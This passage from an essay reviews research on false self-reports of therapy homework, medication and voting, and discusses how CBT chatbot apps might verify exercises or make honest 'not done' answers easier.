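Kraepelien and colleagues' results suggest that what a homework measure covers matters, as well as who provides it. Independent assessors rated how much homework participants did and how well they did it, and these scores accounted for 15% of the variation in depression outcomes. That equals a correlation of about .39, higher than any in the table, but it comes from a single study that left out the third of participants who gave no final ratings.

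In the newer meta-analysis by Kazantzis and colleagues, which covers 17 studies, the differences between client, therapist and objective sources were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Comparing several measures of the same clients would be more informative, but researchers seldom collect more than one. Kazantzis, Deane and Ronan found in *Assessing compliance with homework assignments* that 23 of 32 studies relied on a single source.

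### "Done", but no better

Therapists would probably read a homework log if they had one. In a survey by Bunnell and colleagues, 69 of 100 therapists considered it at least moderately important to know whether clients had completed their homework and how it went. A therapist who sees twenty logged breathing exercises and no improvement may drop the technique or recommend more intensive treatment, even though the client has hardly tried the exercises.

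Psychiatrists face the same problem with medication. *Undetectable or subtherapeutic serum levels of antipsychotic drugs preceding switch to clozapine* distinguishes true treatment resistance, where the treatment does not work, from "pseudo-resistance", where the patient has not received enough of it. *Antipsychotic plasma levels in the assessment of poor treatment response in schizophrenia* (McCutcheon, Beck and colleagues, 2017) examined blood tests from 99 London patients whose clinicians considered them treatment-resistant. In 35%, the drug level was probably too low to work, and in 12% the test could not detect the drug. Only two of the 99 had had their levels tested in the previous year.

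Clinicians usually prescribe clozapine next for such patients, and taking it irregularly carries its own risks. McCutcheon and colleagues could not show that missed doses caused the low drug levels, since some patients were prescribed low doses and others may have broken the drug down quickly. They also did not record what patients had told their clinicians, so the study shows that clinicians can mistake undertreatment for treatment failure, but not that patients misled them by lying.

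A trial of HIV-prevention pills among African women comes closer to a false homework log. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* (Agot, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) compared reports with drug levels in 150 of the women. At 95% of visits, the women said they had taken the pill on at least six of the past seven days, but blood tests supported only 38% of those claims. The tests supported only 26% of the leftover-pill counts that suggested near-perfect use. Counts of returned worksheets, like counts of returned pills, can be as unreliable as what people report.

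The trial found that the pills did not prevent infection, although similar pills had worked in other trials. The investigators thought low use was the likely reason. Without the blood tests, they would have had reports of excellent use and a drug that seemed to fail. No equivalent test shows whether someone has used a CBT technique, so a therapist with a similar log might conclude that the technique failed and never discover the mistake.

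A therapist who doubts a log may not be able to tell whether it is false. Curtis (2013), in *Therapists' beliefs and attitudes towards client deception*, found that therapists held many inaccurate beliefs about the signs of lying. Counseling Today (2016) describes fidgeting, poor eye contact and stuttering as unreliable signs, and a log shows none of them. No study appears to have measured whether therapists who doubt a homework report will question the client, ignore the report or quietly change the treatment.

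### What a false entry costs the user, and what it might save

A user who has lied to her therapist may find it harder to be open about other things. In *Client deception in therapy is associated with worse therapeutic relationships*, Hart, Barnett and Curtis surveyed people who had been in psychotherapy. Those who reported more dishonesty also reported poorer relationships with their therapists and less benefit from therapy. The poorer relationships statistically accounted for part of the link between dishonesty and lower benefit.

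The survey cannot show that lying caused the harm. Clients may lie more to therapists they already distrust, or when therapy is going badly. The questions also covered dishonesty in general. It is unknown whether deceiving a chatbot has any similar effect.

No published study appears to have tested whether falsely logging one exercise makes a user less likely to do the next. She might do the next one to make up for the lie. She might also learn that tapping to log an exercise brings the same praise as doing five minutes of breathing, in which case skipping becomes easier each time.

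A false log may sometimes be better than losing the user. A user who is ashamed of missing a week might delete the app if she had to admit it. If she taps "Done" instead, she still has the app the following week, when she may feel well enough to practise. Suppose one false log in twenty prevents a user from quitting, and she then stays for another 50 evenings and practises on 40% of them. Each false log would then lead to one additional real exercise on average. Nobody has measured how often false logs prevent users from quitting, and the benefit would be smaller if some of those users would also have stayed after answering "no" and getting a kind reply.

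People can also stay in a programme for a long time without doing what it asks. In VOICE, another HIV-prevention trial among African women, more than 90% of participants stayed, according to *Understanding women’s motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE*, but the researchers estimated product use at only 34%. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* reports that no more than 10% of the women it sampled admitted to little or no use, while tests found too little of the drug in about two-thirds of them. In Agot and colleagues' trial, the odds that a claim of regular use was false rose by about 2% with each week a woman spent in the study. If CBT users behave similarly, some of those who stay in the app because of a false log will keep logging exercises they haven't done, and nothing in those logs will prompt the chatbot to offer them anything else.

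## Checking that an exercise was done

Developers who do not want to rely on a user's word can look for other traces of an exercise, such as a message in the chat, a played audio track or a pulse recorded by the user's watch. Inferences from these traces can be wrong, because the traces may be missing when the user did the exercise or look convincing when the user skipped it.

Even researchers have seldom collected such traces. *The Utility of Home-Practice in Mindfulness-Based Group Interventions* reviews 14 studies, all of which relied on participants' own reports. None reported how reliable its logs or diaries were. One study gave participants a pocket-sized logger that stored the date and time whenever they switched it on or off, but they could switch it on without meditating.

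### Exercises done inside the chat

When a user submits a thought record in the chat, the software cannot tell who wrote it. The user could ask another chatbot to write one about a friend who hasn't replied, then paste in the result. Developers could flag text that arrives in one block, or 150 words that appear ten seconds after the question. But this would also flag users who wrote their record in a notes app while the feeling was fresh, and users who find writing hard and asked another program to tidy their sentences. Anyone determined to cheat could avoid the flag by retyping the borrowed text slowly.

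Counting only what happens in the chat could also distort the treatment. A user who catches herself jumping to a conclusion on the bus and questions the thought on the spot has used the skill the thought record was meant to teach, but she has nothing to submit.

### Entry windows and reminders

An app with an entry window accepts a report only during a set period, such as before noon the next day. This prevents late entries, but users can still submit a false "Done" on time. An honest user can also miss the window because she is on a night shift or her phone is dead.

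A reporting window works only if people answer during it. In one trial of paper diaries for pain patients, a wristwatch alarm sounded at the start of each half-hour window, but patients still missed most windows.

| Time allowed for each entry | On time according to patients | On time according to the binder |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 85% | 29% |
| 90 minutes | 91% | 39% |

The alarm helped, since patients in the earlier trial without one made only 11% of their entries within the half hour. But patients with the alarm still claimed about three times as many punctual entries as the binder recorded. Tripling the length of the window raised the share of entries counted as punctual by only ten percentage points, so most of the missing entries were more than slightly late. Punctuality also declined over the three weeks of the study.

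Unlike a wristwatch, software can restrict diary entries to a set time window. In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries*, patients who used the electronic diary made nearly all their entries on time.

Some apps could apply a time window to the exercise itself. In *Combining Behavioral Economics–Based Incentives With the Anchoring Strategy*, Stecher, Cloonan and colleagues (2023) describe a planned trial with subscribers to Calm, a meditation app. A week counts as successful if the app records at least ten minutes of meditation on four or more days. A separate measure counts only meditation within an hour of the participant's planned time. The purpose is to build a habit, and because the measures are separate, someone who meditates late still gets credit for meditating.

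A chatbot that accepted an exercise as done only if the user started it near her usual time would reject a lot of real practice. In *Smartphone Monitoring of Participants’ Engagement With Home Practice During Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction*, Parsons, Madsen and colleagues (2020) recorded when 25 people on a Danish course played their guided meditations. The standard deviation of a person's starting times was about four hours on average. If those times followed a bell curve, a person with that standard deviation would start only about one session in five within an hour of her average time.

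### Audio playback logs

The Danish course asked people to practise for 45 minutes a day, six days a week. The researchers lent them phones with an app that held their own teacher's recordings and logged how long each one played. Participants played a median of three of the six weekly sessions. They listened for an average of 123 of the 270 minutes assigned each week, and for 187 minutes in the first week. They fell short even though they had each paid €467 for the course and agreed to the monitoring.

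One woman who helped design the Danish app said she might "cheat" by starting a recording and leaving the phone while she did something else. The audio also kept running after participants closed the app. Parsons and colleagues therefore counted no more than 60 minutes a day, and the pattern was the same when they lowered the limit to 45. The limit removes impossible totals, but a single meditation that nobody listened to still counts in full.

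The log also misses people who practise in other ways. One participant downloaded the recordings as MP3 files, and others may have used free recordings or meditated in silence. Near the end of the course, the teacher encouraged everyone to practise without a recording, so less playback did not necessarily mean that people were practising less.

Playback is cheap to record. *The Pain Outcomes Comparing Yoga vs. Structured Exercise (POYSE) Trial in Veterans* describes a plan to give participants a portable audio player, costing about $20, that stores the date and minutes of use over nine months. Some researchers count only logins, although a person can log in without playing anything. *Effects of an online mindfulness-based intervention on brain haemodynamics*, for example, measures adherence to a daily meditation of about five minutes by the number of days on which participants logged in to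 a website.

A reward gives users more reason to play a recording in an empty room. In the planned Calm trial, some participants can earn a T-shirt, bag or water bottle by logging ten minutes of meditation on enough days. Faking a session is only slightly harder than it would be with a "Done" button, since the user just has to press play and wait.

### Phone and wearable sensors

Sensors can record the body's response to an exercise, and they work best when that response is large, as it is during a brisk walk. *Methods for assessing exercise fidelity in unsupervised home-based cardiovascular rehabilitation* (Jarallah, Withers and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies of people with heart disease who exercised at home. In 28 of them, researchers used wearable devices to measure how hard participants worked. Diaries, logbooks and questionnaires were slightly more common than wearables for measuring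 how often participants exercised, and none of the studies cited evidence that its measure of frequency was reliable.

Slow breathing produces a subtler change. Parsons and colleagues suggest that a phone could measure the pulse through a fingertip held against the camera, or track breathing from video of the chest and abdomen. Participants in *Self instructed relaxation* (1983) monitored their practice at home by taking their own heart rate, breathing rate and finger temperature. All three changed reliably, and the researchers concluded that this was a useful gauge of home practice. But participants recorded the readings themselves, so someone who made up a relaxation session could make up the readings too.

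A wearable removes that opportunity, but physical signals are still weak evidence that someone did the exercise. An anxious user can breathe slowly for five minutes while her heart keeps racing, and an app that took a falling pulse as proof would reject her honest report. A loose watch might also give a false reading. Someone who skipped the exercise and dozed on the sofa could easily pass. In exposure exercises, a fast pulse on the bus may mean that a man faced his fear or that he ran to catch the bus.

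### Asking for details

A chatbot can ask where the user was when she did the exercise and what she noticed halfway through. Inventing answers takes more work than tapping a button, although another chatbot could write a believable account in seconds.

Honest users may describe an exercise less convincingly than users who make it up. Someone who is exhausted or depressed may remember only that she breathed and went to sleep, which is a reasonable description of a successful breathing exercise at bedtime. Software that treats vague answers as doubtful ends up testing how well people write. If only "Done" leads to questions, a user in a hurry may tap "Not this time" even though she did the exercise.

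Details about how an exercise went are more useful for teaching than for detecting false logs. In *Yoga-based meditation improves self-regulation and well-being in medical students*, students handed in weekly logs of their practice, their sleep and how they felt after meditating, and the instructor used some entries to address individual difficulties. A chatbot that asks what happened during a breathing exercise could similarly uncover an honest misunderstanding, which a test for lying would miss.

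### Telling users that reports may be checked

People might report more accurately if accuracy seemed to matter, even if nobody could verify each entry. In a 1977 experiment, 18 people who had sought help for tension and anxiety learned progressive relaxation, a technique for releasing muscle tension. Before and after treatment, they recorded their own "time in alpha" from bogus biofeedback that supposedly measured how well they could relax. The researchers compared each person's record with outside ratings.

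Before the second assessment, some randomly chosen participants received a "reliability enhancement package", which appealed to their wish to be consistent, explained the consequences of their recording, asked for a public commitment and gave them cues. The others received only attention. Their records were significantly less accurate, and the errors tended to overstate time in alpha.

This result is encouraging because the participants resembled CBT clients and the task involved relaxation. But the experiment was very small, and it tested four ingredients together, so we don't know which of them helped. Participants also made their records in an assessment session, where they may have paid closer attention. Recording a task in that setting is a different problem from deciding whether to admit that you watched television instead of practising.

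A more forceful method is the bogus pipeline, which psychologists introduced in 1971. Researchers persuade participants that a machine or chemical test can detect false answers, whether or not it can. This gives participants a reason to tell the truth, because a lie would expose both the embarrassing fact and the attempt to hide it. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 YEARS OF BOGUS PIPELINE RESEARCH*, combined 31 studies, many of them about attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

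Smoking is closer to homework, because it is something people do and may not want to admit. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley combined 30 comparisons covering 6,437 participants in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking*. In each comparison, some people had reason to think that a breath or saliva test would reveal whether they smoked. Slightly more of them admitted to smoking regularly. The average effect was 0.05 when larger studies counted for more, and 0.13 when all comparisons counted equally. The effect varied greatly with how researchers introduced the test.

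| How researchers presented the test | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | 1 | 1.16 |
| Live demonstration and video | 1 | 0.92 |
| Video | 5 | 0.22 |
| Verbal explanation | 19 | 0.01 |
| Cartoon | 4 | −0.03 |

The two impressive results at the top come from a single study, which compared groups of 15 and 21 people with the same 101 others. Verbal explanations have been tested much better and had almost no effect. A line in an app's terms of use saying that the app may check entries would probably have as little effect.

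The averages understate the effect on people with something to hide, because they include non-smokers, who have nothing to confess. In six comparisons that used a chemical test to exclude non-smokers, the effect was 0.31. In the running example with pressing messages, an effect of that size would reduce the share of skipped exercises that the user logs as done from 45% to about 30%. But Aguinis and colleagues examined one factor at a time, so some of the 0.31 may come from more convincing demonstrations. Nearly all the comparisons also involved school pupils, who may fear getting caught smoking more than an adult fears getting caught watching television.

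### The objection to bluffing

A chatbot could easily bluff, for instance by claiming that it can tell from a user's typing whether she has done her breathing exercise. In *Ethical Issues in the Use of the Bogus Pipeline*, Aguinis and Handelsman present the case for and against such deception as a debate between two psychologists.

The critic objects to more than the usual concealment of a study's purpose. Bogus-pipeline researchers make false claims about what their equipment can do and press participants to reveal things they would otherwise keep private. A person who doesn't want to discuss her smoking can normally give a false answer, but the procedure takes away that protection. The critic adds that deceived participants may trust psychologists less afterwards, and cites several studies in which they did.

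The defender replies that researchers cannot design good programmes from false data, and that participants in other studies hardly minded the deception once researchers had explained it. Neither psychologist would use the method where it doesn't work, and it seems not to work for reports of drinking and marijuana use. According to an article in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, defenders of deception likewise see it as a necessary evil that can prevent misleading findings.

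The critic points out that research participants bear the burden of deception while other people get most of the benefit. This point is weaker in treatment, where an accurate homework log could help the user herself. But the defender's best answer, a full explanation afterwards, would hardly work for a chatbot. An experimenter can lie once and then explain, but if a chatbot explained its bluff, the bluff would no longer affect what the user reported the next morning. The chatbot would have to keep deceiving her for as long as she used it. If she found out, she might also stop believing it when it told her that slow breathing helps.

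An app can avoid this by truthfully showing the user that it logs playback, explaining who will see the log and letting her look at it. Such a notice is more like a live demonstration than a warning in small print, but no one seems to have tested whether it makes homework reports more honest.

The critic also proposes correcting the totals instead of using deception, for example by adding a fixed amount to the number of people who admit to smoking. The defender accepts this for groups but not for individuals. Similarly, developers might learn that 40% of "done" entries are false and still not know whether to believe a particular entry.

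### Four exercises and one that leaves no trace

How much a check can establish depends heavily on the exercise.

| Exercise | Best available record | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing with audio | Playback log and pulse from a watch | The track played and the wearer's pulse slowed | Whether she followed the breathing or dozed |
| Thought record | Text typed in the chat | Somebody completed every step | Who wrote it, and whether she believes the balanced thought |
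| Twenty-minute walk | Steps and location | The phone moved along a route at walking pace | Who carried it |
| Feared conversation | A call log, if it happened by phone | A call to that number lasted four minutes | What she said, and whether she avoided the hard part |

The walk is the easiest of the four exercises to verify, because faking it takes almost as much effort as doing it. A user would have to give her phone to someone else who was going out, whereas she could fake the breathing exercise with one tap. Some real walks still go unrecorded, since a person who wants a break from her phone may sensibly leave it at home.

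The conversation is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose a woman plans to tell her manager that she can't take on another shift. Her location would show only that she was at work, where she would have been anyway. A recording would show whether they talked, but it would also capture the manager's voice, and both of them could speak differently if they knew they were being recorded. She may also have made an honest attempt to talk to the manager, who was out.

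Clinicians have the same difficulty with exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients face a fear and resist the ritual that usually relieves it. Simpson, Maher and colleagues (2009) had no standard measure of how well patients followed the treatment between sessions, so they developed a rating scale, described in *Development of a Patient Adherence Scale for Exposure and Response Prevention Therapy*. Part of the homework is not doing something, such as not washing one's hands after touching a door handle, so a sensor has little to record when a patient succeeds.

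Reappraisal done entirely in the head leaves no record. A user may notice that she is assuming the worst and think of another explanation without writing anything down. She might feel calmer afterwards, but that wouldn't show she had done the exercise, since a pleasant text message could have the same effect. CBT aims to make this kind of thinking habitual, so the most successful users may give the software the least to check.

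### Whether she did it well

A record that someone exercised shows little about how well they did it. None of the 41 studies that Jarallah and colleagues reviewed assessed whether patients performed the movements accurately. One study used an avatar coach and a camera to guide patients, but its researchers did not report assessing the movements. Researchers will find it much harder to measure the quality of slow breathing or a balanced thought than that of squats and arm raises.

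Amount and quality are also easy to confuse. Clinicians use the *Homework Compliance Form* from NIDDK, an American health research institute, to estimate what percentage of the week's homework a patient completed. A patient who does an hour of homework on two days a week falls into the same category as one who plays an hour-long tape every day but only for 15 minutes. Their totals are similar (2 hours and 1.75 hours), but the second patient may never have reached the end of the tape.

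A language model could grade a thought record by checking for a specific situation, real evidence and a balanced conclusion. This would catch some records filled in only for show, such as one whose balanced thought is just "it's fine". But a clumsy record from a user who struggled for ten minutes would probably score worse than a fluent one written by another chatbot, so grading would also give users a reason to have their homework written for them.

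### What checking costs

Some people will not accept monitoring. Of the 30 people who registered for the Danish course, one moved to another course time, three deleted the app before returning their phones, and one used the MP3 files. Parsons and colleagues had promised that the teacher would not see anyone's data. They had no procedure for asking the three participants why they deleted the app, but suggest that these participants may have practised little or disliked sharing the information. If these three practised less than the others, the average without their data would overstate how much the class practised.

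Monitoring can also reduce work. The centre that ran the course did not normally collect practice forms because handling them took too much time, and an automatic log also saves participants from filling them in. Checks that require participants to wear a watch or answer questions are more work and intrude more on their privacy. A location log can show where someone sleeps and which clinic she visits, whereas a playback log shows when she relaxed.

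None of these studies randomly assigned people to have their home practice monitored or not, so they cannot show whether monitoring makes people practise more or drop out sooner. Paper diaries tend to overstate practice, as Tran and colleagues found with their tablets. The Danish participants played about as many sessions as people in other courses report on paper, so they may have practised somewhat more than those people actually did, though it is also possible that monitoring made no difference.

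Any increase in dropout would be serious for an app, because most users already leave quickly. Stecher and colleagues cite a review in which the typical mindfulness app kept only 4.7% of its users after 30 days.

Checks can also damage trust by casting doubt on honest users. Suppose a playback log misses 15% of the breathing exercises a user really does, because she does them without her phone. Suppose also that she leaves the track running on one in ten of the evenings when she logs an exercise she hasn't done.

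| "Done" entries from 100 evenings, as in the running example | Gentle messages | Pressing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real exercises without playback | 6 | 6 |
| False reports without playback | 5 | 25 |
| Share of entries without playback that are honest | 53% | 18% |

If a chatbot challenged every "Done" logged without supporting evidence, more than half of its challenges would be wrong when its messages were gentle. With pressing messages, four out of five challenges would be right, mainly because those messages had produced so many false reports. A developer who used pressing messages might therefore conclude that challenging users was justified.

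The check would also become less useful as users learned how it worked. If users who received pressing messages left the track running for half of their false reports, playback would support about 46 entries, 14 of which would be false.

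## Making it easy to report that an exercise was not done

Checks make it riskier for a user who skipped her breathing exercise to choose "Done". A developer can instead give her less to gain from doing so, by making "Not this time" quicker and less embarrassing to choose. This approach requires no sensor and casts no doubt on honest users. Most of the evidence for it comes from surveys about voting.

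### Forgiving questions and face-saving answers

Some people who stay at home on election day later tell an interviewer that they voted. One of the two main remedies survey researchers have tried is forgiving wording, which makes the undesirable answer sound common and acceptable. Since 1952, the voting question in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has opened with a statement that many people couldn't vote because they weren't registered, were ill or had no time.

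Another approach is to offer face-saving answers. In 1994, Belli, Traugott and Rosenstone replaced the "yes" and "no" answers to a question about voting with four statements. Two of these let people say that they thought about voting but didn't, or that they usually vote but didn't this time. Someone who chooses the second can admit to not voting and still present herself as a good citizen. A CBT chatbot could similarly offer "I meant to, but didn't" when it asks about an exercise.

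*A Meta-Analysis of Solutions to Turnout Over-Reporting*, part of Tsai's PhD thesis, combined the results of such experiments. Across 14 of them, face-saving options raised the share of people who admitted not voting by 40%, for example from 20% to 28%. Forgiving wording raised it by 22%, but only two studies compared it with neutral wording, and both measured voting in unusual ways.

Small changes to forgiving wording have had inconsistent effects. In an experiment that Tsai describes, telling people that "around half" of voters had been unable to vote produced 30% more admissions of not voting than saying "many". Saying "around one out of two", which means the same as "around half", made no difference, so the 30% increase may be partly luck. Forgiving wording has also had inconsistent effects in questions about other sensitive topics.

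*How to survey about electoral turnout?* (Morin-Chassé, Bol and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test of face-saving options, a set of 19 online experiments run after elections in Canada and four European countries. Everyone read a forgiving introduction. A random half then answered yes or no, and the other half chose from four statements like Belli's, so any difference came from the answer options alone. Reported turnout was 7.6 percentage points lower with the face-saving options. The effect ranged from 18 points in the Paris region after a European election to zero in Ontario, and 11 of the 19 results were statistically significant.

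Other results are weaker. Democratic Audit's *Asking specific targeted questions can overcome misreporting and bring about greater accuracy* (2014) describes an Austrian telephone experiment with similar options. According to Morin-Chassé and colleagues, these options lowered reported turnout by 4.6 points, which could be chance (p = .08). They also describe an Israeli experiment that combined face-saving options with a long introduction to help people remember. The new question made no clear difference a few weeks after the election. A year after, reported turnout was 7 points higher than with the standard question, though this too could be chance. The Israeli researchers suspected that the long introduction had put more pressure on people to say they had voted. A chatbot that explains at length how normal it is to miss an exercise might also make missing one seem serious.

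### Admitting to breaking a rule

Pandemic restrictions resembled homework in that people had instructions about everyday behaviour and researchers asked whether they had followed them. Daoust, Nadeau and colleagues (2020), in *How to Survey Citizens’ Compliance with COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, ran three experiments in Canada that asked people whether they had done things such as visiting someone's home in the past week. Half the respondents got a plain question. The others first read that some people had carried on with various activities, and that some wanted to change their behaviour but couldn't.

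| Added to the plain question | Increase in people admitting a breach |
|---|---|
| Forgiving introduction only | 2 to 3 percentage points |
| Introduction and the answer "As seldom as possible" | About 3 points on two of three questions |
| Introduction and the answer "Only when it was necessary/occasionally" | 8 to 11 points |

The last version roughly doubled the number of people who admitted a breach, and about half of them did so by choosing the new answer. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the introduction from that of the extra answer. But the introduction did little on its own, and in the voting experiments, changing the answers had an effect when everyone had read the same introduction. A developer with time to change either the introduction or the answer buttons, but not both, should probably change the buttons.

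Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues (2021), in *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures*, then tested the strongest version in 12 countries. Admissions of non-compliance rose by an average of 9 to 16 points, depending on the behaviour, and rose in 47 of 48 comparisons.

Some of that increase may have nothing to do with shame. The new question offered three ways to admit a breach and the plain one offered only "yes", so some people may have chosen a middle answer because it was there. To test this, the researchers asked Canadians about activities the government had not banned, such as non-essential shopping. Admissions rose by about 3 points for these and about 10 for behaviour that broke the rules. But in the 12 countries, the largest increase was for having friends or family over, which was generally allowed.

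Danish and German researchers used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which ones. Neither study found clear evidence that people were hiding breaches.

Face-saving buttons would help most in a chatbot that pressures its users, because users lie more often there. In the running example with pressing messages, users skip 62 exercises in 100 evenings and admit to 34. If the buttons increased honest "no" answers by 40%, as in the voting surveys, users would admit to about 48, and false reports would fall from 28 to 14. With gentle messages, users already admit to 54 of the 60 they skip, so the increase could not exceed 11%. Developers of a chatbot with pressing messages could also just remove the pressure.

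### Reports of missed medicine

Patients who take a daily pill have agreed to a task and must later say whether they did it. *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study* reports on 130 women in a trial of HIV-prevention pills. In a computer questionnaire, 21% said they had intentionally overstated their pill-taking to study staff at least some of the time, and 3% said they did so all the time. The true figures may be higher, since some women may also have hidden this in the questionnaire.

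*Microbicide clinical trial adherence*, which covers trials of products designed to prevent HIV infection, suggests that counsellors in early trials may have encouraged women to exaggerate their use by setting a goal of 100%. It also suggests that women may stop admitting missed doses if they learn that doing so means a longer visit. Researchers on HIV treatment have recommended asking about short periods, using neutral wording and acknowledging that people sometimes miss doses. These lessons from experience are sensible, but they do not show how much more honest the answers become.

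One HIV-prevention programme got fairly accurate answers with neutral interviewing. About 83% of the people who reported taking a pill in the past three days had measurable levels of the drug. Agot and colleagues found 38%, but among people who claimed near-daily use, which is a harder standard than one pill in three days. People in the programme could also choose whether to take the pills at all. A CBT chatbot can offer a similar choice by letting users turn down an exercise when it is suggested, so that they don't have to hide later that they skipped it.

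Researchers have also tried giving people an incentive to tell the truth about their medication. In *Association of medication adherence with treatment preferences*, people with the incentive scored 4.08 out of 5 for adherence and those without it scored 4.04, practically no difference. Somewhat fewer people with the incentive said they were never careless about their medication (39% against 47%), but with about 190 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

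### Partial credit

A user who wrote down an upsetting thought but stopped before looking for evidence has done part of a thought record. If the only buttons are "Done" and "Not this time", neither is quite true. A third button, "Did part of it", is more accurate, and it also gives someone who did very little a less embarrassing answer than "Not this time".

Partial credit also fits some evidence about what helps people recover. Freeman describes a 2026 study of CBT delivered by mobile app in which persisting with homework despite difficulties predicted a greater reduction in symptoms. A user who tried for two minutes and gave up may have persisted more than someone who found the exercise easy, but a log with only two buttons might record that she did nothing.

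Offering more answer options also makes users' responses more varied. According to *Cognitive and Field Testing of a New Set of Medication Adherence Self-Report*, over-reporting can push nearly everyone to the top of a scale, leaving researchers little variation to analyse. A log with only two buttons is especially prone to this.

Developers still have to decide how to count a middle answer. Tsai found this problem in surveys that let people say they were "not sure" but had "presumably" voted or not voted. The new options raised admitted non-voting by 33% if the first answer counted as voting and the second as not voting, by 52% if both counted as not voting, and by 20% if both were left out. A chatbot should therefore store "Did part of it" as a separate answer. If the software later counts it as "Done", the user who took three breaths while brushing her teeth will again get full credit.

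### Streaks, praise and privacy

No experiment appears to have tested whether removing streaks makes homework reports more honest. A running total would give users less reason to lie than a streak does. If the app shows that a user has done 40 exercises, a skipped evening leaves the number at 40, and a false "Done" adds only one. But some people practise to keep a streak going, and a total loses some of that motivation.

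Praise is harder to redesign, because users need some encouragement to keep making an effort. But if a chatbot praises users only when they choose "Done", it also rewards false reports. It can instead respond with the same warmth to "Done" and "Not this time", and save specific praise for work done in the chat, such as typing out a balanced thought. This helps less with exercises done elsewhere, such as breathing exercises or riding a bus to face a fear.

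Help should not depend on completing exercises either. In The Psychologist's *Are we asking for too much from our clients?* (2019), an anonymous assistant psychologist describes therapists who discharged severely depressed patients for not completing a weekly mood diary, or refused to continue sessions when clients hadn't done their homework. This is one person's account, but a client of such a therapist would have a strong reason to invent an entry. An app gives users a similar reason if it locks the next lesson until they log an exercise.

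The user may also be more honest if she controls whether her therapist sees the log. The women in the pill study used a computer to report exaggerations they had kept from staff, although the computer's question also differed from the staff's. The user should choose before the first exercise, and her choice should cover the whole log, because her therapist could guess that a single hidden entry meant "no". If she hid the log, though, her therapist would lose useful information.

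Survey researchers have tried stronger ways to protect respondents' privacy, with little success. In one method, people toss a coin in secret and answer "no" if it lands tails, whatever the truth, so a "no" does not reveal their true answer. Tsai reports that some estimates of turnout from such methods exceeded 100%, which suggests that many people did not follow the instructions. A chatbot could not use this method because it needs to know whether each user practised.

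### Two check-ins about the same missed exercise

Suppose a user's manager cancelled a meeting, and the user assumed she was in trouble. The chatbot asked her to complete a thought record about it in a notebook that evening, and she didn't. In both versions below, she admits this the next morning.

| Moment | Pressing check-in | Low-pressure check-in | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
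| Opening question | "You finished your thought record last night, didn't you?" | "Some evenings don't leave room for a thought record. How did it go yesterday?" | An honest "no" no longer contradicts the chatbot. |
| Buttons | "Done" or "Failed" | "Finished it", "Did part of it", "Meant to, but didn't" or "Not this time" | She can admit the truth without calling herself a failure. |
| Reply to her "no" | "Oh no, there goes your 12-day streak! I was really hoping you'd manage it." | "Thanks for telling me. You've done 12 so far, and those still count." | Telling the truth costs her neither the streak nor the chatbot's approval. |
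| Follow-up | Two compulsory questions about why she missed it | "Did anything get in the way? You can skip this question." | A false "Done" no longer saves time. |
| Next step | "Let's make sure you do the whole thing tonight." | "Would it be easier to write down just what happened and what you thought?" | An honest answer can get her an easier exercise. |
| Privacy | "Your therapist will see that you missed this." | "Your therapist sees this log only if you chose to share it." | She has less reason to perform for her therapist. |

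The optional follow-up saves time only if "Finished it" leads to a similar question, such as what the user noticed while writing. Otherwise "Not this time" could again be the slower answer, or it could become the quicker one, which would tempt a busy user to say she hadn't done an exercise when she had.

A chatbot could also ask how the user's evening went, and then ask about the exercise. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Belli, Moore and VanHoewyk. Before saying whether they had voted, people had to think about how they had travelled to the polling place, what the weather was like and whom they had met. According to Tsai, this produced 22% more admissions of not voting than forgiving wording alone, but the effect was clear only in the last of three surveys, about three months after the election. It probably helped people whose memories had faded, so it might improve a weekly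 review of homework more than a question about last night. A chatbot that asks only what got in the way assumes that the exercise wasn't done, so a user who did it must correct the chatbot.

### What therapists do with missed homework

Many CBT therapists would treat the missed thought record as a clue that the task, its timing or the support for it was wrong. If the user fell asleep, the chatbot could move the thought record to lunchtime. If she didn't know what to write, they could do one together in the chat. Nikolaos Kazantzis told Freeman that homework may require skills clients haven't learned yet, such as identifying their thoughts. If thinking about her manager upset her too much, she could start with a milder event. A user who prefers doing things to writing about them might learn more by asking her manager why the meeting was cancelled.

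The same approach applies to exposure. Katie McDonnell, a clinical psychologist in London, suggests setting exposures in places the client already goes, so that the exercises become part of their routine. A man who avoids buses but walks past a bus stop every morning could begin by waiting there for five minutes.

A completed exercise can also be a sign of trouble. The psychologist Keith Dobson told Freeman that thought records several pages long may mean a client has too much homework. A chatbot that asks only about missed exercises would praise this client and assign another exercise.

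These responses work only if the chatbot uses the answer to adjust the exercises. If it thanks a user for admitting that she fell asleep, then sends the same exercise at the same time again, she learns that being honest made no difference. No published experiment appears to have compared check-ins that press users with forgiving ones in a CBT chatbot, or tested whether adjusting exercises in this way makes users more candid.

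### Asking every morning

Nearly all the survey evidence comes from questions that people answered once, but a chatbot may ask the same question 60 times. By the tenth morning, the user may no longer read the sentence about busy evenings, and which button is nearest her thumb may affect her answer more than the wording does. She will also have learned what each answer leads to. If "Not this time" has twice brought a long conversation, a friendly introduction is unlikely to persuade her that the answer is welcome. Repetition could also make it easier to report a missed exercise, if she has done so several times and nothing unpleasant has happened.

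When a chatbot asks about exercises every day, telling a user on Wednesday morning that many people miss an evening may make them feel less ashamed about Tuesday but also less obliged to practise that night. Election surveys can tell people that many others didn't vote without affecting whether they voted, because the election is over. The coin experiment by Suri and colleagues suggests that some people follow a rule partly because others do, so telling users that others skip exercises could weaken that motive. "Some evenings don't go to plan" is safer because it excuses one evening without suggesting that hardly anyone practises.

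### Whether easy excuses reduce practice

People sometimes do an unpleasant task because they will have to account for it, and a chatbot that accepts every excuse may remove that reason. According to Freeman, Dobson has argued that technology may help by making clients more accountable to themselves and their therapists.

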